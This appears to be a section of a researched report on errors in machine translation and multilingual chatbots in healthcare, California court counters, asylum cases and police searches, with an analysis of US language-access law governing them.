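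Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues divide researchers into two camps in their September 2026 review of this dispute, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. One camp holds that medical truth does not depend on language, so the same question should get the same answer in every language. The tuberculosis question in the Hausa study illustrates this view well, because stopping treatment after two months is dangerous whatever language the patient speaks.

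Others argue that the correct answer can depend on local guidelines, resources and customs. Bui and colleagues give the example of osteoporosis, which weakens bones. American guidelines combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while guidelines in German-speaking countries use a tool with about 50 additional variables. Both draw on the same international research. A patient near the threshold might qualify for treatment under one set of guidelines but not the other, even if neither doctor made an error.

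### When a benchmark marks local advice as wrong

The adaptation side's most practical example is *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025), which used part of OpenAI's HealthBench test to evaluate Myna Bolo, a chatbot about sexual and reproductive health for women in Mumbai, India. HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and detailed marking criteria written with 262 doctors from 60 countries. Myna Bolo answered 244 of the 330 selected questions, and HealthBench's automated grader gave those answers consistently low scores.

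When asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, Myna Bolo recommended low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla, but lost marks because the criteria called for fish from the American market. Asked about breastfeeding in public, it correctly said that Indian law does not prohibit it, but the criteria required a mention of US law. For a question about the cost of having a contraceptive coil fitted, it gave Indian prices, but the criteria called for US insurance information and prices in dollars.

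At least one low score was fair. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was depressed, could not sleep and cried every day. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor. The criteria included giving examples of antidepressants, and Dey and colleagues object that these need a prescription in India. But they need one in the United States too, and Myna Bolo could have told her that effective medicines exist without prescribing one.

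The study is also limited as evidence about language, because its questions and answers were in English. It shows a problem with place rather than language. Two of its authors, who worked with the organization that built the chatbot, judged which low scores were unfair. The paper does not report what share of the low scores the American criteria caused.

### What professionals think

Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants chose between an answer based on scientific knowledge regardless of language and one that reflects the medical approaches of the culture where that language is spoken.

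| | Participants | Chose the same answer in every language |
|---|---|---|
| Medical professionals | 170 | 54% |
| Language-technology researchers | 121 | 61% |
| Anthropologists | 57 | 19% |

In Germany, 65% of medical professionals wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States. Only the German result differed clearly from an even split.

The survey did not include patients as a group or any countries outside Europe and North America. Its either-or question also left out the important possibility that the answer should depend on where the patient is treated, not on the language. Bui and colleagues themselves warn against treating language as a guide to culture, since a question in Spanish could come from a doctor in Madrid or a health worker in rural Mexico. Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Designing Beyond Language*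 that the Spanish speakers whom patient navigators help in the United States include US-born people and immigrants from various countries.

For a patient who uses a minority language, much of the dispute disappears once the chatbot has the patient's location. The table shows what should stay the same and what may change.

| Question | Same everywhere | Depends on place or person |
|---|---|---|
| May I stop tuberculosis treatment after two months because I feel well? | No | Where to get more medicine |
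| Which fish can I eat while pregnant? | Choose fish low in mercury | Which fish local shops sell |
| Do I need treatment for osteoporosis? | What weak bones can lead to | The national guideline and the patient's own risk |
| What does it cost to have a coil fitted? | What a coil does | Local prices and insurance |

A Hausa speaker in London would then get British rather than Nigerian guidance, in Hausa. Food and family customs may still call for different examples, but the chatbot would have to ask about those customs. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates questions with one correct answer from those whose answers may vary. They also found no study of whether patients make better decisions with consistent answers or adapted ones.

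## What has gone wrong in courts, asylum cases and public offices?

Most of the medical evidence comes from researchers who set out to count errors. In law and public services, the evidence comes mainly from lawyers and translators who found an error while working on someone's case. Their reports show how a mistranslation can derail an asylum claim or a conversation at a court counter, but not how often this happens. The largest collection of reports concerns an app that California's courts used for nearly five years.

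### The app at California's court counters

California's courts give priority to hearings when they schedule interpreters, so clerks at the counter often have to help visitors without one. The state's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, developed an app for these conversations. According to its *Notice and Agenda of Open Meeting* (2025), the council launched the app in July 2021 and offered it to 28 courts. California Rural Legal Assistance's *Language Access in California Courts* (2026), which the legal-aid firm and other groups filed as comments in August, puts the number higher, at 32 or more county courts at various points from about 2020 until April 2026.

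The clerk and the visitor spoke or typed, and the app transcribed and translated each message. It covered more than 130 languages and dialects, using a customised Google model for Spanish and the neural system behind Google Translate for the rest. The council meant it for short, simple exchanges when no other language help was reasonably available.

In December 2023, legal-aid lawyers began requesting records of the app's use from the council and 13 county courts. The transcripts they obtained show the words the app recognized and its translations of them. The lawyers added a qualified translator's version of several messages for comparison.

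| What the person meant | What the app transcribed | What the app's translation said | First mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor has a DUI (a drink- or drug-driving case) | "DIU" | The visitor has an IUD (a contraceptive coil) | Speech recognition |
| A clerk explains how to ask a judge to reduce a fine | "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" | The same nonsense, in Spanish | Speech recognition |
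| A clerk explains a plea of "no contest" | "no contest" | "There is no competition", in Spanish | Translation |
| A visitor fears being harmed by the person they want a restraining order against | The Spanish for "if he, she or you do something to me" | "If you do something to me" | Translation |
| A Punjabi speaker does not have much money | Not reported | "I have so much money" | Unclear |

The best-known of these errors came from speech recognition rather than translation. The visitor was speaking Spanish but used the English abbreviation "DUI". The speech recogniser transcribed it as "DIU", the Spanish abbreviation for an IUD, and the translation model translated that correctly. In the "fever" conversation, the clerk probably said something like "asking the judge to reduce the fee", and the app again accurately translated an incorrect transcript. A reviewer who compared only the transcripts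 with the translations would have missed both errors, as with "liberty disease" in the nose clinic.

The app transcribed "no contest" correctly but mistranslated it, as if the phrase came from a report on a football match. In American law, a defendant who pleads no contest accepts a conviction without admitting guilt.

The restraining-order message was ambiguous in the original because Spanish often leaves out the subject of a verb. The app had to supply one and used "you", so the clerk read that the visitor was afraid of the clerk. An interpreter could have worked out who was meant from the rest of the conversation, or asked.

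Typing avoids speech recognition, but unusual spelling and formatting can still cause errors. In December 2021, a visitor who had apparently received a ticket for driving without a licence typed that they had a "diguay", a Spanish speaker's spelling of how "DUI" sounds. The app didn't recognise the word and left it unchanged in the English translation. The visitor was trying to explain that they could not get a licence for another three months. The clerk missed this and asked for the licence by "1:17 this date", and the app translated "1:17" as a time of day.

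This would have been a good time for the app to abstain, because it could not translate a word and the sentence made no sense without it. Nothing in the transcript suggests that the app warned either person.

### What happened to the visitors

The visitor with the DUI wanted the case's final document because a lawyer needed it, apparently for immigration proceedings. The clerk asked what paperwork they meant, and whether the case was new or old. After a second garbled message, the clerk said the court had no cases for them. The visitor in the "fever" conversation owed $700 and had said they could not pay, so the form the clerk was trying to explain may have been their only chance of a reduction.

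Another conversation broke down after the app transcribed a visitor's words as "Honda navi" and then "No vivos handanovic", perhaps because it was processing the speech as the wrong language. The clerk replied, "I don't understand." When the visitor asked why, the clerk answered, "Because you don't make sense," and then, "We're done."

According to California Rural Legal Assistance's press release *Advocates warn about California courts testing unproven technologies on vulnerable residents* (2026), such errors cause people to make uninformed decisions, miss court dates and filing deadlines, and lose chances to reduce fines. The advocates' formal comments are worded more carefully, stating that errors "likely" led to incorrect information or "may have" undermined people's rights. They do not track the outcome of any visitor's case, so someone who left the counter confused might have missed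 a deadline or might have returned with someone who could interpret.

The comments also omit the number of conversations the advocates read. They describe the records as "rife" with similar errors, but ten bad conversations would be 5% of a set of 200 and 0.02% of a set of 50,000.

Some courts hardly used the app. Sleap (2026) reports in *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault* that staff in the civil business office of San Diego's court used it about once a month between 2022 and spring 2026. Clerks there preferred a telephone interpreting service. They found that the app worked poorly with fast speakers and that software updates sometimes delayed service. They also reported that it was unavailable in Mandarin, although the council had made a Mandarin video explaining how to use it.

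The council knew about some of these limits. In 2025 the National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises courts, presented the results of a survey of the 28 courts. Fifteen people from 11 courts responded, including IT staff, managers and clerks. In focus groups, staff from five courts agreed that the app worked well for short, simple exchanges but should not be used for complex ones. The researchers listed legal terminology, longer messages and transcribing the public's speech among the app's weaknesses.

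A clerk cannot always tell in advance whether an exchange will be simple or complicated. The DUI conversation began as a very simple request for a document and became complicated because the app misheard one abbreviation. Staff satisfaction would not be good evidence of accuracy either, as clinicians' ratings of ad hoc interpreters in the California clinic study showed.

In 2026, the Judicial Council of California invited vendors to supply a "next-generation voice translator" to replace its old app in courts across the state. Advocates first called publicly for a halt on 4 August, in the Legal Aid Foundation of Los Angeles' *Advocates call on CA Judicial Council to suspend automated translations* (2026). They said the old app had been out of use since April, so in practice the campaign was about its replacement.

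In October, Sleap reported that the council had cancelled the statewide rollout and said the service must first undergo a review of its accuracy and efficiency. In this reply, the council neither confirmed nor disputed the advocates' account of particular conversations.

### Why the first test missed these errors

The council had tested the technology before it launched the app. The Judicial Council of California's *Voice-to-Text Language Services Outside the Courtroom* (2020) describes how a working group compared software from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of typical counter conversations. Cost was part of the appeal, since certified telephone interpreters charged $1.49 to $1.99 a minute, or $15 to $20 for a ten-minute call.

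Testers scored 423 transcriptions and 151 translations from 0 to 5. A 4 meant that every word was right but the meaning in context was imperfect, and a 2 or 3 meant that the output was unintelligible. Google and Amazon did best at transcription, averaging 3.8, and Google did best at translation, averaging 4.0. An average below 4 means that even the best transcription systems must have failed to transcribe some recordings intelligibly. The group still found the technology accurate enough for a pilot, and suggested that testers' technical difficulties might explain low scores.

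The test could not have caught "IUD" or "fever", because testers passed only perfect transcriptions on to the translation stage. This kept the two scores separate but left out transcription errors that carry over into the translation. If speech recognition got 70% of messages completely right and the translation model got 80% of those right, this kind of test would report 70% and 80%, but visitors would get a fully correct translation of only 56% of messages (0.7 × 0.8).

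The test also covered only English and Spanish. The group recommended that the pilot focus on Spanish and measure the app's errors, using saved conversations to look for trends. The council instead offered more than 130 languages. An expert reviewed the Spanish conversations to help improve the app, but according to the advocates, nobody reviewed those in other languages. Without such a review, mistakes such as telling a clerk that a Punjabi speaker had plenty of money were likely to go unnoticed.

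Even the test scripts contained a translation error. In one script, a tenant says in Spanish that the manager told her in a letter to maintain the yard. In the report's English version, he told her to pay him for yard maintenance. That difference could matter in an eviction dispute. Reference translations need checking too.

### Asylum claims

A mistranslation can do more damage in an asylum case than at a public office counter. Applicants often have few documents to support their accounts, so officials compare what they said at different times, and an inconsistency can look like a lie.

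The most repeated case first appeared in Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (April 2023). Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, described a woman who had fled Afghanistan. The woman said in interviews that she had been alone during a particular event, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A US judge rejected her claim because the two accounts did not match. Mirkhail reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

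The details have shifted as others have retold the story.

- The woman spoke Pashto, according to Rest of World. In May 2023, an unnamed translator told PBS News Hour's *Translation technology jeopardizes Afghan asylum-seekers* (2023) of what seems to be the same case, but called it a recent translation from Dari.
- Mirkhail's organisation later wrote, in Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond’s language rights interventions*, that the machine had changed every "I" in the woman's statement.
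- The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, repeats the story as a "reported case" without naming anyone who reported it.

These accounts could be imperfect memories of one case, or they could mix up two similar cases. None reproduces the original statement, the translation or the judge's decision. Mirkhail saw the documents, and a changed pronoun is a believable error (the California app made a similar one). But nobody outside the case can check whether the judge had other reasons for the refusal.

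Respond Crisis Translation also describes a survivor of domestic violence who said she had been abused by *mi jefe*, literally "my boss", which some Spanish speakers use for their father. By the organisation's account, software translated the phrase as "my boss", and the woman was at first denied asylum and won only after the organisation's translators stepped in. The literal translation turns abuse within a family into abuse at work, which could undermine a claim based on domestic violence. A 2023 article in The Guardian made the story widely known, but the organisation was the source for that too.

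The fullest account comes from a Brazilian man who goes by Carlos, who told the news site Context in September 2023 about his six months in immigration detention in California. Carlos cannot read or write and speaks only Portuguese, so he completed his asylum papers by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. Samara Zuza, the translator who later helped him, said that the form sent to the court had the wrong city and state and that sentences were reversed. She believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to be released. He got out in May 2020, after he and Zuza had started working together.

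Carlos could not check the form, since he could read neither the English nor a Portuguese back-translation. He used the app himself because he had no translator, so a rule against officials using translation software would not have helped him. Respond Crisis Translation blames the government's machine translation for another refusal, but Rest of World's article does not say who translated the Afghan woman's statement.

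Software can also cause harm by not working. Ariel Koren, who founded Respond Crisis Translation and used to work for Google Translate, told Context about lawyers whose translation app kept breaking down while they interviewed a woman. They ran out of time and missed a crucial detail of her account of domestic abuse.

### The 40% figure

Many accounts of AI and asylum include a figure of 40%, which comes from a prediction by a translator, Muhammed Yaseen. He told Rest of World in April 2023 that "if we rely on machines", he expected at least 40% of decisions on refugees' asylum applications to be incorrect. He gave no data or method.

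His organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, made the claim sound firmer in *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* by quoting him without the words that mark it as his expectation. By September it had become a claim about past cases. Koren told Context that one of the group's translators had estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on.

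A problem in a case is much less serious than a wrong decision, and cases that reach a crisis translator are more likely than most to have gone wrong already. Neither version is a measurement, and nobody has published one. A measurement would require a random sample of asylum files, the original statements, a record of who or what translated them, and a count of how many files translated by people contain similar errors.

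It is unclear how much the immigration system uses machine translation. ProPublica found in 2019 that officials were told to use Google Translate to examine refugees' social media posts. According to Rest of World, large translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertise machine translation, but agencies decide whether to use it. Google told Context that it rigorously tested all 133 languages it supported at the time.

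Almost all of these cases come from one organisation, which provides human translation, asks for donations on the same website and argues that AI is taking translators' jobs. It has a stake in the subject, but it is also well placed to find such errors. Koren said in 2023 that it had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications, and few judges or lawyers could notice a changed pronoun in Pashto.

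### Consent to a police search

American courts have examined machine translation more closely in police cases, because a defendant can challenge how officers obtained evidence. Police may search a car without a warrant if the driver freely consents. The prosecution has to prove that the consent was free, and the judge considers all the circumstances, including how well the driver understood the officer's request.

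In United States v. Cruz-Zamora, decided in 2018, a Kansas highway patrol trooper had stopped a Spanish speaker who knew little English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate and, wanting to search the car, asked, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?" This literally means "Can I find the car?" or "Can I look for the car?" The usual verb for searching a vehicle is *registrar*. The driver seemed to agree, and the trooper found a large quantity of drugs.

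The federal judge threw out the evidence, concluding that the prosecution had not proved clear and informed consent. Professional interpreters had testified about the literal meaning of the question, and the driver had said during the stop that he did not understand some of what the trooper asked.

Prosecutors also argued that the trooper had acted in good faith, which sometimes makes evidence from an unlawful search admissible. The judge rejected this too, finding it unreasonable to rely on Google Translate to obtain consent when more reliable interpreting was available.

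Machine-translated consent can still be valid after this ruling. The ruling comes from a trial-level federal court, so other judges need not follow it, and the outcome depends on the facts. A driver who answers in full sentences and signs a well-translated form gives better evidence of understanding than one who says "yeah" to an odd question. Better software would probably choose *registrar*, but the prosecution would still have to show that the driver understood.

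The evidence in this case is much firmer than in the asylum stories because there was a record of the words used, experts explained them under oath, and a judge decided the legal consequences. But cases like this reach a judge only when the police find something and the defendant has a lawyer who questions the translation, so a driver who misunderstands the question and has nothing in the car will probably never appear in a court record.

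### Public notices and government apps

In January 2021, the Richmond Times-Dispatch reported that Virginia was using Google Translate for its Covid vaccine information. The English version said the vaccine was not required, but the Spanish version said it was not necessary. A reader could easily take this to mean that the health department thought people didn't need it.

In early April 2023, the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto condemning the Taliban's ban on women working. Pashto speakers mocked it, and some claimed that not one sentence was legible. The embassy deleted the post. Rest of World, which reported the episode, does not establish whether software or a person translated the message, so the episode is better evidence of missing review than of machine error.

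Government apps can also mistranslate. Leila Lorenzo of Respond Crisis Translation told PBS News Hour that her organisation had received reports of mistranslated Haitian Creole in CBP One, the app that migrants then used at the US border. She said the app relied on machine translation alone, but she gave no examples of the mistranslations.

Some offices leave the translation to the person who needs help. According to California Rural Legal Assistance, staff at a self-help office in Yuba County gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence an English packet for requesting a restraining order and told her to use Google Translate. She would have had to rely on it both to read the questions and to write her account in English, with no way to check either translation.

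Anyone who could read the language could see the mistakes in Virginia's notice and the embassy's post, and people pointed them out. When an error occurs in a conversation at a counter, only the two people talking hear it, and both may miss it. News reports therefore probably over-represent public mistakes.

### Measured tests of translation and chatbots

A better way to judge software is to test it on the documents that offices send out. In July 2026, Rodríguez and Jiménez-Crespo published a comparison of language-model, neural and human translations of vital government documents. Vital documents, such as hearing notices, are those people need to use a service or protect their rights. California Rural Legal Assistance cites the comparison as part of its evidence that a qualified translator should review machine translation, but gives no error rates from it.

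There is less evidence on chatbots. Many legal-aid and benefits chatbots answer in several languages. To test them usefully, researchers would have to ask each one the same questions in every language it offers and have a lawyer or benefits adviser who speaks that language check the answers.

In 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration that included the newsrooms Proof News and Factchequeado, asked five language models election questions in English and Spanish. More than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. Language was therefore only part of the problem, because even perfect Spanish translations of the English answers would have contained incorrect information 43% of the time. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

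### When invented law meets a translation error

A legal chatbot can be wrong about the law and also wrong about what someone said. Some systems translate the question into English, generate an answer and translate it back. If the chances of a serious error at the three steps are a, b and c, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole exchange is free of them is

(1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c)

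If each of the two translations has a 5% chance of a serious error and the legal answer has a 10% chance, the chance that all three are free of serious errors is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 81%. Nearly one exchange in five would contain a serious error.

Errors can also hide one another. In this invented example, a tenant writes in Punjabi to ask about an eviction.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
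| The tenant's question | "I have not received the court papers. Do I need to do anything yet?" |
| Translation into English | "I have received the court papers. Do I need to do anything yet?" |
| The chatbot's answer | "Yes. File an answer at the court. You can get 30 more days by telephoning the clerk." (No such right exists.) |
| Translation into Punjabi | "Yes. Give the court a reply. You can get 30 more days by telephoning the clerk." |

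The first translation drops "not". The chatbot then invents an extension. The last step replaces "file an answer" (submit a formal document) with words that could describe a phone call. If the papers arrive the next day, the tenant may call the court, believe the matter is settled for a month, and lose the case by default.

Checking one step at a time would miss many of these errors. A translator who compared the two versions of the answer might correct "reply" but would have no reason to question the extension. A lawyer who read only the English would catch the extension but would not notice that "not" was missing. To catch all the errors, someone who knows the local law has to compare the tenant's original question with the final answer.

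A model that answers directly in Punjabi avoids the two translations, but it can still invent law or apply the law of the wrong place. In Wong's test of medical advice, Gemini seemed to infer a patient's country from the language. A legal chatbot that did the same could give a Spanish speaker in Fresno a deadline from Mexican law. It might cite a real statute, which would make the mistake harder to spot than an invented deadline.

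### How this compares with the clinical evidence

The asylum stories are most like the Ramirez case. They show believably how one misunderstood word could lead to a terrible outcome, and people dispute the details. But the Ramirez case produced a lawsuit and interviews with the doctors, while most of the asylum stories rely on the memory of a translator who worked on the claim.

California's transcripts are closer to the recordings of interpreters in clinics. They are better in one respect than most tests of live medical translation, because they capture people with real problems and show what the clerk did next. But the advocates chose examples to support a complaint, whereas the clinic researchers counted every error in the visits they recorded.

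The legal evidence includes no blind comparison of human and machine translations like the one in the Seattle study. Without one, we can't tell whether the California app did worse than a telephone interpreter, a bilingual clerk or a visitor's son. Courts also have no agreed equivalent of a clinically impactful error. A translation error that causes a missed deadline and ends a case should count for more than a clumsy greeting, but no study described here has graded legal translation errors by severity.

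The results from medicine apply only partly to courts and asylum cases. Medical and legal settings often use the same speech recognition and translation models, so the performance gap between Spanish and languages such as Somali probably exists in courts too. But medical error rates are little help in predicting how well the models will translate legal terms like "no contest", or whether an asylum officer will treat a pronoun changed in translation as a lie.

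The California records could supply much of what is missing. Researchers could take a random sample of the saved conversations in each language, have two legal translators grade every message, and compare the results with recorded calls to telephone interpreters at the same counters. With the courts' permission, they could also check the case files to see who missed a deadline or paid a fine that a judge might have reduced.

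They could also run the transcripts through a current language model, which might well guess that a visitor who mentions a lawyer has a DUI rather than an IUD. To test newer speech recognition, they would need the original audio, which the courts may not have kept.

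## What do interpreter standards and the law require of machine translation?

American hospitals must have a qualified human translator check machine translations of important documents. No federal rule for courts is as specific. Courts' duties come mainly from a general ban on discrimination, which the government has narrowed since 2025. Neither set of rules fits live speech translation or chatbots well.

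### What a qualified interpreter must be able to do

The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained its standard to hospitals in a letter, *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024). A qualified interpreter must have demonstrated proficiency in both languages, so a nurse who only describes herself as fluent does not qualify. The interpreter must also be able to interpret accurately and impartially, "without changes, omissions, or additions", while preserving the speaker's tone and emotion, and must follow the profession's ethics, including confidentiality. Translators must meet the same standard in writing.

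Relatives easily break these duties, often with good intentions. A son interpreting for his father may soften a cancer diagnosis, leave out his father's complaint about a nurse, urge him to accept surgery and then tell the rest of the family about the diagnosis. HHS advises hospitals to avoid using even a professional interpreter who knows the patient.

The definition covers ability and conduct but sets no maximum error rate. The professional interpreters in the California clinic study were qualified even though they made frequent errors, so a software company cannot show that its product meets the definition just by matching their error rate.

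Two national bodies certify medical interpreters with at least 40 hours of training, but the health rule does not require a certificate, and the bodies offer oral exams in only a few languages. Under *Machine Translation* (Spulak, 2025), a guide from the National Center for State Courts, court interpreters are qualified only if they hold a certification specific to legal work. Federal courts currently certify interpreters only in Spanish, so a federal judge who needs a Dinka interpreter has to assess that person's skill in another way.

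### Asking for clarification and stepping aside

Interpreters' codes of conduct also cover what to do when an interpreter is unsure. Under the 2005 standards of the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care, an interpreter who has not understood tells everyone in the room and asks for an explanation. Interpreters must also correct their mistakes and disclose the limits of their skill. The National Center for State Courts' model code requires interpreters to tell the court if they have any doubt that they can do the job competently, and advises them to turn down cases likely to exceed their abilities.

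A human interpreter can abstain by asking about one phrase and then continuing, or by withdrawing so that the hospital or court can find someone else. Under today's codes, a Spanish interpreter sent to Rita Quintero, the Tarahumara speaker whom a Kansas hospital kept for 12 years, would have to report that Quintero knew little Spanish.

Software can imitate withdrawal by handing over to a human. A language model could also seek clarification by working out which word is in doubt and asking the speaker a sensible question about it.

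Not every interpreter follows the codes, but a hospital can at least hold a person to a duty to speak up.

### Machine translation under the health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health-care law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. HHS added specific requirements for machine translation in 2024. The full text is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, where the section is numbered 45 CFR 92.201. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if at least one of these conditions applies:

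- The text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English proficiency (LEP).
- Accuracy is essential.
- The original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The table shows how the conditions would probably apply to four invented examples.

| Hospital document | Conditions met | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for injecting insulin at home | All three | Required |
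| Letter moving a scan to Tuesday at 9 | Accuracy is essential | Required |
| Leaflet advising patients to "keep an eye on" a rash | Non-literal language, and perhaps the other two | Required |
| Sign pointing to the cafeteria | None | Not required |

The rule makes no exception for good software or for languages with plenty of data. In ordinary use, a translator would have to review Claude's 100 Spanish discharge instructions, none of which was unacceptable, as well as Azure's Somali ones. The rule doesn't specify how to carry out the review or how many errors may remain, so a quick reading by a qualified translator might satisfy its wording even if it missed errors.

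Where none of the conditions applies, the letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. In an emergency, for example, it allows an ambulance worker with no other language help to use machine translation while someone looks for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. The letter gives HHS's reading of the rule and is not itself binding.

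### Live speech and chatbots

The machine-translation paragraph refers to "underlying text", and HHS's letter describes machine translation as "text based". A lawyer could argue that the paragraph also covers speech apps, since they usually produce a transcript, but nobody can review each sentence before the patient hears it.

Another paragraph of the rule, which probably matters more, requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter when a patient is entitled to interpreting. The definition of a qualified interpreter includes professional ethics, so software does not meet it. A hospital that offered only an app for a discussion about consent to surgery would very probably break the rule.

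Patients may decline an interpreter, but the rule does not settle whether the hospital may then use an app. In an emergency, the rule lets an untrained adult interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives to confirm or add to what was said, but it has no similar exception for software. HHS's ambulance example appears only in the letter. That example also depends on the app having saved the conversation, since otherwise a translator would have nothing to check.

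The rule requires a connection without lags or irregular pauses for human interpreters working by telephone or video. If HHS applied this standard to apps, LingualAI's long delays would be hard to defend.

The machine-translation paragraph seems not to apply to a hospital chatbot that answers directly in Hausa, because there is no English original for a translator to compare with the answer. Under the general duties, the hospital must still take reasonable steps to give people with LEP meaningful access, and its language help must be accurate and timely. It would struggle to meet those duties if its chatbot told English speakers to finish their tuberculosis treatment but told Hausa speakers they could stop. If the chatbot gave both groups the same bad advice, the problem would be medical safety rather than language access.

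A separate section of the regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support clinical decisions. That section might cover a chatbot used to assess how urgently a patient needs care. Neither section specifically requires a hospital to test a chatbot in each language before patients use it.

### Title VI and "meaningful access"

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to courts, public offices and hospitals that receive federal money. It bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin but does not mention language. The Supreme Court applied the ban to language in Lau v. Nichols (1974), when it ruled against San Francisco schools that taught Chinese-speaking pupils in English without helping them to understand it.

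Federal agencies developed this into a duty to take reasonable steps towards "meaningful access". California Rural Legal Assistance quotes a January 2025 Justice Department definition, under which people with limited English proficiency should get accurate, timely and effective communication at no cost. Their access should not be significantly restricted, delayed or inferior compared with English speakers' access.

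Title VI has no provision on machine translation, but the Justice Department has dealt with it in agreements that bind only the organisations that sign them. Its 2024 settlement with Cherry Creek School District in Colorado defined translation as work by a human translator and expressly excluded Google Translate. Another agreement bars Fort Bend County in Texas from relying solely on automatic translation for written materials.

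Suppose a county court replaces its Vietnamese translators with unreviewed software to save money, and Vietnamese speakers then miss deadlines. Nobody meant to harm them, but the policy hurts one group more than others, which lawyers call disparate impact. In Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), a case about Alabama's English-only driving test, the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Federal agencies could still act on it under their own regulations.

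### Federal changes since 2025

In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked a 2000 order that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English proficiency. In April, the Justice Department withdrew its 2002 guidance to funded organisations, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources* (2025).

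In July 2025, the attorney general used the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025) to suspend LEP.gov, the government's language-access website, and encourage agencies to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation". The attorney general did not ask for human review but called for accurate translation of any multilingual information that an agency considered critical to its mission.

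Under the memo, new guidance was also due for public comment within 180 days, by about 10 January 2026. In March 2026, the notice on the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still said LEP.gov was suspended until new guidance appeared.

The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that the order and the memo apply only to federal agencies and do not change what hospitals or state bodies with federal funding must do. Later rules did affect those organisations. In December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, and HHS did the same in July 2026. Both departments will still pursue intentional discrimination and may use statistics as evidence of it.

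As a result, people with disparate-impact claims are "effectively without recourse under Title VI", according to LeadingAge (2026), an association of non-profit providers of aging services. In the Vietnamese example, the federal government would now have to prove that the court intended to discriminate. According to the attorney general's memo, a language policy can be a cover for national-origin discrimination, but such cases are rare. California Rural Legal Assistance takes a broader view and cites a 2003 Ohio case in which a judge held that failing to translate food-stamp materials could be intentional discrimination.

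The Justice Department's December rule left some duties to translate in place. 28 CFR 42.405(d)(1) still requires funded organisations to take reasonable steps to provide written information in other languages when a significant number of people need it, and California Rural Legal Assistance was relying on this provision in August 2026. States can also require more. The advocates argue that California's anti-discrimination law requires its courts to provide interpreting and translation both in and outside formal hearings.

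According to the advocates, two federal documents published after the memo support human review. GSA's *Translation and Interpretation Services SIN 541930 Ordering Guide*, updated in December 2025, helps agencies buy language services and advises against machine translation without qualified human review. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency*, published in May 2026, calls for human reviewers whenever agencies use machine translation or AI.

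Neither document creates a legal duty, because the first is purchasing advice and the second is a report from the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, which can only make recommendations. Still, the commission has members from both parties and approved the report unanimously, so support for language access is not purely partisan.

A bill before Congress would write federal agencies' language access duties into law, according to Slator's *New Federal Language Access Bill Proposed in US House of Representatives* (2026). Four Democrats introduced it in January 2026.

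### Is the health rule still in force?

The Section 1557 rule still contained the requirement for human review on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi cancelled only the parts of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS confirmed in a June notice that the other provisions "remain in force" (Federal Register, 2026). The July change to HHS's Title VI regulations did not alter the Section 1557 rule.

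A hospital that sends out an unreviewed machine translation of a discharge sheet in Somali therefore breaks a specific rule, whether or not it meant to discriminate, but a court breaks no such rule by sending out a hearing notice translated the same way.

The health rule could still face a challenge. Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, and the Justice Department argues that regulations under Title VI cannot forbid what the law itself permits. An opponent could similarly argue that the translation requirement goes beyond the law because an unreviewed translation is not intentional discrimination.

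It is less clear whether anyone enforces the requirement. HHS's June notice confirms that it applies but describes no investigation or penalty over machine translation. A fact sheet by the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights provides some indirect evidence. Many organisations told the commission that hospitals provided better language access than social services offices, perhaps because of the Section 1557 rule. Hospitals may also have bigger budgets for interpreting. Most of the organisations thought Spanish speakers were well served but that speakers of less common languages had trouble getting interpreters.

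### Advice for state courts

Spulak's guide gives state courts more detailed advice. It advises them never to use machine translation for court events, for conveying legal or procedural information, or for long or complex conversations. It allows machine translation for drafts that a professional legal translator then reviews, and for short exchanges outside the courtroom.

Exchanges suitable for machine translation include telling a visitor where the bathroom is, referring them to a legal-aid office, and getting a rough idea of what help they need. Even directions can have legal consequences, so Spulak urges caution when a visitor asks where to file papers or find a particular courtroom. She also wants staff trained to recognise when a simple exchange becomes complicated, as it did in the California DUI case.

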